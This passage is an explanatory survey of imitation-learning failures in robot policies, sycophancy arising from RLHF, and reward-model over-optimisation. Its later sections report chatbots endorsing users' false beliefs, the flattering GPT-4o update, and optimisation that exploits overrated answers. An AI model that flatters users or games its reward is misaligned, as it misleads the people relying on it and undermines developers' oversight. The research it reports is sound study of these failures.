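De Haan and colleagues describe the failure as *causal confusion*, in which the policy mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for its cause. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that policies fail this way but dispute this explanation. A statistical confounder is a common cause that the data do not record. In these experiments, the previous state and action influence both the current observation and the next action, but the learner can observe them, so they are not confounders in this sense. With enough data covering every situation, and a model flexible enough to represent the expert's policy, cloning would recover that policy however strong the misleading correlations were.

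In their view, the problem starts with too little data or a model that cannot match the expert, and *feedback* then makes it much worse. The policy's errors change what it observes next, so it sees a different mix of inputs than it did in training. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*.

The damage can grow with the square of the length of a run. Suppose a policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert encountered, and a run lasts T steps. The chance of an error somewhere in the run is at most about Tε. After the first error, the policy may be in a situation that no recording covers, where it could be wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. If each step costs at most 1, the extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

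T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a policy that always recovered immediately would make 0.1 errors per run on average, but the bound allows 10. Doubling T doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, assuming unlimited data. C is the largest factor by which the policy visits any situation more often than the expert did, and u is the most that one wrong action can worsen performance if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

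| Regime | Can the model match the expert? | Does the expert visit every situation the policy gets into? | Bound on the extra cost of plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | yes, once the policy matches the expert | 0 |
| Goldilocks | no | yes, at least occasionally | TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | no | no | T²ε |

In the hard regime, someone has to ask the expert what to do in the situations the policy gets into. DAgger does this repeatedly and adds the answers to the training data, which reduces the bound to uTε, where ε is now the error in those situations. When Wen and colleagues tried DAgger on their robots with 1,000 expert queries, it scored 2,170 on Walker2d and −15 on Reacher. These scores are much closer to the expert's than those of their own remedy, which uses no queries. On Hopper, DAgger scored 1,120, barely more than the remedy, so copying the previous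 action can't be the only problem there.

For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose keeping the existing recordings but weighting each step by how many times more often the policy encounters that situation than the expert did. Running the policy in a simulator shows how often it does. In the traffic-light example, the light is green and the previous action was braking in only 5 of the 1,000 recorded steps. The copying policy never leaves the light, which is green half the time, so it spends about 500 of every 1,000 steps in that situation. Each of the five recorded steps therefore gets a weight of about 100. Repeating the earlier calculation with these weights raises the probability of accelerating from 25% to 97%, and the policy sets off. Its new behaviour changes the weights, so the process has to be repeated several times.

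Spencer and colleagues also tested plain cloning on seven standard control tasks, with 25 expert runs for each. It nearly always came within the expert's margin of error. On their version of Hopper, for example, it earned an average of 3,258 against the expert's 3,554, and on HalfCheetah 4,605 against 4,487. They also repeated experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and report that better optimisation and different models gave reasonable results. Some of the apparent causal confusion may therefore have been poor training. This doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' results, because hiding the velocities takes a task out of the easy regime, as Spencer and colleagues acknowledge.

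If Spencer and colleagues are right, engineers should be able to fix the problem with better models and wider coverage, without working out what causes what. The traffic-light example supports their claim about better models, since a policy that reads the light perfectly fits the data better than one that copies the previous action. But a policy that reads the light correctly only 97% of the time will keep copying however many ordinary recordings it is trained on. Neither side suggests that held-out error can reveal the problem, and both sides' remedies need a simulator, rewards from trial runs or answers from the expert.

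### Newer policies and longer histories

Most of these experiments used policies that output a single best estimate of the next action. Many robots now use *diffusion policies*, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. Such a policy can produce different chunks from the same observation. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these policies also copy the previous action. They predicted each action from only the one before it and used the ratio of errors without the logarithm, so 1 means the policy is as repetitive as the expert.

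On three simulated tasks, the older kind of policy scored above 1, the expert's level, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The diffusion policies scored roughly between 0.01 and 0.1. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of their past actions. The low scores don't quite establish this, because a policy that moves jerkily for some other reason would also be hard to predict. Random sampling may also contribute to the low scores. At the green light, a policy that always chose the likelier action would stay stopped, but one that accelerated with a probability of 25% in each frame would set off after about four frames on average.

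Their remedy, *past-token prediction*, is nearly the reverse of Wen and colleagues'. The policy has to output its past actions along with its future ones, which forces it to retain information about the past actions. During a rollout, it can also generate several candidate chunks and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot did. On four real tasks that require memory, such as moving exactly two scoops from one place to another, policies with this training succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for policies without any history. Policies with history but without the extra training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

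Deleting information about past actions and preserving it can both help, because the two kinds of policy erred in opposite directions, with the expert's own runs in between. Wen and colleagues' remedy could overshoot, as it made the actions on Reacher and Walker2d less predictable than the expert's.

Later studies disagree about why past-token prediction works. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. All their ordinary policies already predicted past actions, as the original diffusion policy did, and long histories still hurt some of them. They found that part of the benefit came from the fact that Torne and colleagues had also trained the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then frozen it. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *BPP* that the same kind of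 freezing made their policies substantially worse. The two groups used different networks and tasks, and nobody has reconciled their results.

How much past-token prediction helps also depends on the task. In Sobol Mark and colleagues' tests on real robots, it raised success from 5% to 40% on a mug-swapping task and from 21% to 52% on a stacking puzzle, but success stayed at zero when the robot had to search drawers for a key. They argue that past actions are useful only if they reveal how far the task has progressed. A robot pulls its arm back from a drawer in the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the key.

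#### When more history hurts

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the danger of long histories has been exaggerated because earlier studies used too little data or unsuitable networks. One of their tasks is to push a block to the centre of a table, move away, and then push it back to the side it came from. With 24 demonstrations, policies with long histories did worse than policies with short ones, even though the task requires memory, but with 48 or 96 they did better. Network design also mattered. The network that Torne and colleagues had used mostly failed in these tests, even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it.

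When the long-history policies failed with few demonstrations, they usually failed at pushing. Those that got the block to the centre and back generally returned it to the correct side. In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on some tasks but not all. When a robot had to balance a bar after feeling where its weight lay, all the failures of the policy with past frames were failures of control. When the robot had to remember which drawer held a cube, half the failures were of control, and it often chose the right drawer but missed the handle. When it had to count cubes, all the failures were of memory.

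Sobol Mark and colleagues saw a failure that is hard to describe as simply repeating the last action. A robot that was supposed to scoop marshmallows sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, apparently replaying a sequence from the demonstrations regardless of what the camera showed. The researchers attribute this to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations by skilled operators include only a few of them. Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

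In one of Sobol Mark and colleagues' experiments, a change that improved the fit to expert runs made the robot perform worse. The simulated robot had to enter the password 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions changed in every run. It had to remember how many buttons it had pressed, because the digit 1 comes up four times. The researchers added a loss that trained the network to report this number. The network became more accurate on unseen expert runs, but on the policy's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the share of passwords entered correctly fell from 56% to 19%. Presumably the network had learned to infer the count from incidental features of smooth expert runs, which change as soon as the robot misses a button.

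Predicting longer chunks made the policy less fragile. Policies that predicted 50 actions at a time made errors about the number of buttons pressed 2.9 times as often on their own runs as on expert runs, compared with 7.2 times for policies that predicted 10. This fits the copycat explanation, because the last action predicts the next 50 steps much less accurately than it predicts the next one. If the switches in the traffic-light example are evenly spaced, copying matches 99% of next actions but only about 75% of the next 50. Policies that predicted 50 actions but carried out only 10 before predicting again also did much better than policies trained to predict 10, so the benefit came from the training.

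It is still unclear whether more data would solve the problem. In the mug task, extra demonstrations at first made the long-history policy worse, but with enough of them it matched the best method that Sobol Mark and colleagues tried. This supports the view of Spencer and colleagues. Dashora and colleagues got less encouraging results on a toy problem in which a point had to move to one of two goals, and the policy saw the correct goal only once, at a random moment. The success rate fell as the policy had to remember further back, and it seemed to level off even as they added demonstrations.

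Other remedies restrict what the policy receives from the past. Sobol Mark and colleagues used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to pick a few important frames, such as the moment a drawer opened. Across their four real tasks, success averaged 54% with these frames, 13% with evenly spaced past frames, and 14% with no history. Dashora and colleagues used such a model only during training, to teach a smaller network to compress the history into a short summary. Policies given this summary succeeded 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for policies given selected frames. They think whole frames, even well-chosen ones, give the policy too much detail that it can overfit to.

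### Choosing a policy by its held-out loss

Agarwal and colleagues compared held-out loss with success rate across saved versions of their policies. The task, in which a robot fits a square part over a peg, came from robomimic, a collection of robot tasks by Mandlekar and colleagues (2021). They used 50 demonstrations and a network that copes less well with long histories. As the history grew longer, training loss and held-out loss both fell, but so did the success rate, so the problem would not have shown up in a check for ordinary overfitting. They trained only once for each history length, and they warn that the results are noisy.

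In their main experiments, they used held-out loss only to shortlist versions of the model. From most training runs they saved the five versions with the lowest held-out loss, the five that best matched held-out actions by a second measure, and three from late in training. They then tested every saved version in simulation and reported the best result. This avoids relying on the loss for the final choice, but it slightly overstates performance. If 13 versions all had a true success rate of 50% and each ran 200 independent trials, the best would score about 56% on average.

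Some held-out measures are better than others. Codevilla and colleagues trained with absolute error instead of squared error because earlier work had found absolute error more closely related to driving performance. But no measure can make up for recordings in which copying works. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, point out that in the usual driving datasets a car's future path depends heavily on its initial motion, so a planner can score well by extending that motion without understanding the traffic. They built a benchmark from Waymo's driving data to measure this, along with a simulator in which the planner's decisions have consequences.

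Spencor and colleagues recommend measuring how often the policy disagrees with the expert in situations the policy itself gets into. This requires a simulator or a robot, and an expert who can say what they would do in those situations. In the traffic-light example, the copying policy disagrees with the driver in 1% of the recorded steps. In its own rollout, it always brakes, so it disagrees whenever the light is green, which is half the time. The policy that goes by the light disagrees in 3% of steps, both in the recorded data and in its own rollout.

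## Sycophancy from fitting human preferences

RLHF first fits a reward model to people's choices, then trains the language model to get high scores from it. A chatbot can learn to endorse users' false beliefs even when the reward model fits those choices well. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, a reward model that predicts their choices well has to favour those answers too. Improving its fit only makes it reproduce the raters' preference more exactly.

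Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out both steps mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they sort the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. To isolate the effect of the raters' preferences, they assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

### From raters' choices to rewards

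The standard formula linking rewards to choices is called the *Bradley–Terry model*. It also works in reverse, giving the lead in reward from the probability:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Here y₁ is an answer that endorses the user's false belief, y₀ is one that corrects it, and P is the probability that a rater prefers y₁. The *mean reward gap* is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this gap equals the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs, so the rewards reproduce the raters' bias in full.

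Suppose P is 73% for every pair, which corresponds to scoring agreement one point higher than correction. The best-fitting reward model then has an average loss of 0.58 on these comparisons. A reward model that scores both kinds of answer equally has a loss of 0.69, and one that scores corrections one point higher has a loss of 1.04. This is misspecification, and held-out comparisons from the same raters would not reveal it.

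Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower mean reward, because lopsided results count for more. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the other tenth, which are crude flattery, win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the comparisons overall, but their mean reward gap over the corrections is about −0.09.

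The argument also holds when the fit is slightly imperfect. Suppose the reward model's predicted probabilities are off by 2 percentage points on average, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%. Shapira and colleagues prove a bound that implies a gap of 1 can then shrink by at most about 0.22.

### From rewards to answers

Developers next maximise the reward minus the KL penalty. Writing β for 1/τ, where τ is the price of moving away from the starting model, the policy that does this best is

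π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z.

The policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by a weight that grows with the answer's reward. Z is the average weight over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β shifts more probability towards high-reward answers. Real training only approximates this policy.

Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the probability of agreement by

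Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. If β is small, that happens when the mean reward gap is positive.

For example, suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores exactly one point more than every correcting one. At β = 1, the probability of agreement becomes

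0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 0.54.

At β = 2, it is 76%. The table adds a starting model that hardly ever agrees and a reward that favours corrections by one point:

| β | Starts at 30%, gap of 1 | Starts at 1%, gap of 1 | Starts at 30%, gap of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 3% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 7% | 5% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% | 0.3% |

A gap of 1 means that raters prefer agreement 73% of the time, yet at β = 5 the first model agrees 98% of the time. Maximising a score turns a majority preference into nearly constant behaviour, as it did with the huskies that were mostly labelled as wolves. A model that starts out confident of the truth takes longer to change, because it produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

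When optimisation is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose agreeing answers all score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Corrections then average only 0.5, so weak optimisation (β = 0.1) raises the share of agreeing answers slightly, from 30% to 31%. Strong optimisation (β = 1) lowers it to 7%, because it heavily favours the few corrections that score 5. If a few unusually persuasive endorsements get the top scores instead, strong optimisation can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average. Developers who measure only the difference in average reward could therefore be wrong about whether agreement will rise or fall.

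A simpler way to use a reward model is *best-of-N* selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for this method, in which an answer's reward rank replaces the exponential weight. If a model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the answer selected from four agrees 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, of the time.

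### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are using factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or asks whether the model is sure of its first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct any error, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The answers generated to support the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged a first answer.

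They then used the same reward model for best-of-N selection among answers from a separate language model. A larger N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the measured gap favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Some match was likely because the reward model that picked the answers had also measured the gap, but the gap predicted the direction of the change even though the answers came from a different language model. That language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

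The experiment does not show that the raters caused the gaps. A small reward model could also favour a false answer because it cannot distinguish true answers from false ones. The two instructions may also have produced different styles. Answers written to support the user may sound warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the questions are also poor tests, such as one in which the user guesses that the chatbot's favourite colour is blue.

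### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked at the human comparisons themselves. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 then compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression predicted the human choice from these features alone:

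P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ),

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The fitted αᵢ shows how much the feature counts. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the features.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

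These two preferences conflict when the user is wrong. Raters tend to favour a response that endorses the user's belief, and they can penalise it for being false only if they notice the error. That would explain why the reward models in the later experiments favoured agreement on some prompts and correction on most. A reward model's held-out accuracy cannot show which response it would score higher in these cases, because it is an average over all comparisons, including the many in which the true answer also agrees with the user.

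Sharma and colleagues tested the conflict with 266 common misconceptions. They wrote a bare correction of each one, and a language model wrote two more responses, a correction with an explanation and a convincing endorsement of the misconception. The endorsement was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

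Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access, so this experiment tested whether they could recognise that a persuasive argument was false, not whether they enjoyed being agreed with. Their errors therefore resemble the labellers' factual mistakes described earlier.

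### How much preference training adds

Training on preferences does not always make models more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. But two measures rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model's feedback on a text followed the user's opinion of it more closely, and the model more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

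They also added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the same reward model scored it. The answers selected by these scores were consistently less sycophantic. The reward model had therefore learned something about which answers were truthful that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. They tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after every major stage of training. The three benchmarks measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it shares the user's opinions, and how flattering and evasive it is when giving personal advice.

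After supervised fine-tuning, in which the models imitate good answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. By contrast, SmolLM3's score on personal advice rose from 41% after pretraining to 77% after supervised fine-tuning. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on the opinion benchmark. It came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, after preference training had ended.

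These results do not contradict the theory, which predicts an increase only when the gap favours agreement. Its prediction also depends on how often the starting model already agrees. Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each answer in the training data activated a direction inside the model associated with sycophancy. For all three models, the answers raters chose scored higher on average than the ones they rejected, so the preference data did lean towards sycophancy. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training.

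Preferences may also have had an earlier influence that this comparison misses. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the answers that the three models imitated. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence, but they found that one dataset of human preferences scored lower on the sycophancy direction than the models' own training data, which is weak evidence against it. All three models are small, and their developers trained them directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model.

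### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

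The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the new reward and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

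Several checks had looked good before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | some said that the behaviour felt slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | not part of the release process |

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on users' ratings, their preferences between answers and their usage, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of approval. A model that had become better at pleasing users would be expected to do well on the test. Only the experts' impressions came from a different source, and OpenAI released the update despite them because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy evaluations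 to its release process, and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Sycophancy in current models

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user keeps pressing for a favoured answer over five messages. In one scenario, the user wants help to justify manipulating test data. With an ordinary prompt, the share of conversations with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. About a third of the failures were serious, and 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them. To make the scenarios hard, Pulipaka and colleagues built two for each setting and, where possible, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed.

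Instructing the models to put accuracy first reduced the sycophantic failure rate to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models could evidently avoid most of their sycophantic answers. But Gemini also became colder. In a separate set of conversations, it failed to properly acknowledge users' feelings or situation 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. A more carefully written prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced Gemini's sycophantic failures to 24.9% without making its replies colder, though the prompt had been tuned to the benchmark's scoring rules.

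Giving a model information about the user can also make it agree more. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, which raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those who invited it.

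Similar models can score very differently on different sycophancy benchmarks. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, used 350 adversarial prompts and scored sycophancy from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42. A generation between them scored much worse, so greater capability had brought no lasting improvement. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) asked ten models about conflicts in people's work and private lives. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the three most sycophantic, with an average above 4.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic. Several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, validated users more in private conflicts than in work ones. A low score on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model will be candid in another setting.

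### When users want agreement

People often want agreement, and a critic could say that a model trained on their preferences is right to provide it. Sometimes the user is simply correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human comparisons and had a language model judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

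| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate. When the prompt made an invalid moral claim, raters in Community Alignment, who come from five countries, slightly preferred less agreeable answers, while the ordinary users who vote in Chatbot Arena strongly preferred more agreeable ones. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more because they share the beliefs those prompts express. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

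A reward model can learn to favour agreement regardless of truth even when raters are unbiased. Suppose raters always choose the true answer, and users are right 80% of the time. The agreeing answer then wins 80% of comparisons, so a reward model that cannot distinguish true claims from false ones will score it ln 4, or about 1.4 points, higher, including when the user is wrong. Agreement is a shortcut feature, like grass in photographs of cows. A reward model that could recognise true claims would fit the data better, so a better fit here would reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of the same risk and suggest balancing the training data by whether users' claims are valid.

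The harder cases are those where people prefer to be told that a false belief is true. The comparisons then record their preference correctly, but whether a model should satisfy it depends on what its designers want it to do. OpenAI's published guidelines explicitly discourage sycophancy, so for OpenAI, data that accurately record this preference still misrepresent the task. Users may not stand by the preference either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. People who like an answer because they think it is impartial would presumably like it less if they knew the model had adapted it to their views.

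This reply is weaker where there is no fact to get wrong. Someone grieving may want comfort, which can be given without endorsing anything false. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. But a reward model trained on people's choices may reward endorsement as well as warmth.

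### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y).

They ask for the smallest change to the trained policy that prevents it from agreeing more often than the starting model did. The best penalty for a given prompt is

λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)},

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights e^(βr) of the agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with a constant gap of 1, the ratio m₁/m₀ is e^β, so the penalty is 1. It cancels the gap, and the model goes back to agreeing 30% of the time. If the reward already favours corrections, the penalty is zero.

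Shapira and colleagues proved that no other policy that meets the condition is as close, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce. They did not test the penalty in training, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made answers chosen by best-of-N sampling less sycophantic.

Even a perfect penalty of this kind would leave the starting model's own sycophancy in place, which is a serious limitation if supervised fine-tuning produces most of it. Developers also need to know which beliefs are false, which raters and reward models often get wrong. Penalizing all agreement would remove that need but harm users who are right. If a model agreed with such users 80% of the time and the rewards were otherwise equal, a penalty of 1 at β = 2 would reduce this to 35%. Because training rewards whatever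 escapes the penalty, a model could also learn to endorse beliefs in ways that the agreement detector misses, such as selective framing.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that replacing human raters with an AI judge that follows written rules might avoid the raters' biases, but the rules can reintroduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

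They selected 20 values likely to have this effect and trained a small Llama model on each one, once with instructions that emphasised the value and once with instructions that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, and the others 36.9%. The difference had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and was still growing at 1,000. With 20 values picked at random, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the effect depends on how the instructions define good behaviour.

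## When reward rises and quality falls

A reward model can score nearly all ordinary answers correctly and still be unreliable at identifying the best ones. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection both search for answers with high scores, but an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model badly overrates it. As the search intensifies, it finds more overrated answers. In *over-optimisation*, the reward keeps rising while quality stalls and then falls.

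Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores 99.9% of them exactly right. The remaining one in a thousand has a quality of −2 but gets a reward of 10. Given random pairs of answers, this reward model would pick the better one about 99.8% of the time, so a held-out check would hardly reveal the flaw. Best-of-N selection finds it quickly:

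| Answers to choose from | Chance that they include an overrated one | Average reward of the chosen answer | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 10.0 | −2.0 |

The first gains in reward almost entirely reflect gains in quality. Between 100 and 1,000 answers, the average reward more than doubles, but all the improvement in quality disappears.

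### The first measured curves

Tracking quality with human raters is expensive, because people have to judge new answers at every stage of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement by replacing the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. Its scores defined quality, and it labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and recorded the scores that this model and the gold model gave its answers.

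The gold score followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-N, the distance depends only on N, through KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The slope of the best-of-N curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a score of 1 at d = 2. That distance means a KL of 4, or a choice among about 147 answers. Choosing among 10 answers already gives a score of 0.83. Past the peak, the score falls to 0.95 at 1,000 answers and 0.66 at 60,000. It returns to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. With these values, stopping somewhat too early lowers the score only slightly.

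Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning, which puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), cannot be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite. Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N did for a similar effect, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

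Larger reward models led to higher peaks, and β shrank smoothly as they grew. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped a lot, but repeating the same ones four times did not. Weak evidence also suggested that reward models with equal held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. In these experiments, therefore, fitting the reward model more closely to its labels helped, and the harm came from fitting the language model too closely to the reward model.

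The usual KL penalty limited the distance, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors in the reward do not explain the fall. If the reward equals quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then an answer whose reward is r above average has an expected quality of

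r · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

above average. With equal variances, half of every gain in reward is real, however large the gain. Quality would lag behind the reward but never fall. A fall requires errors that get worse on unusual answers, as in the opening example. Gao and colleagues think most of it comes from answers unlike those the reward model trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

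One sample question is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest out of ten answers. The top answer out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with nearly four times the reward but a much lower gold score. The top answer out of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. Single questions do not follow the average curve, and the gold model is only a rough substitute for human judgement.

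### What later studies added

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons, but the same problem appears. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in the formula may not mean much. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several reward models partly reduces over-optimisation.

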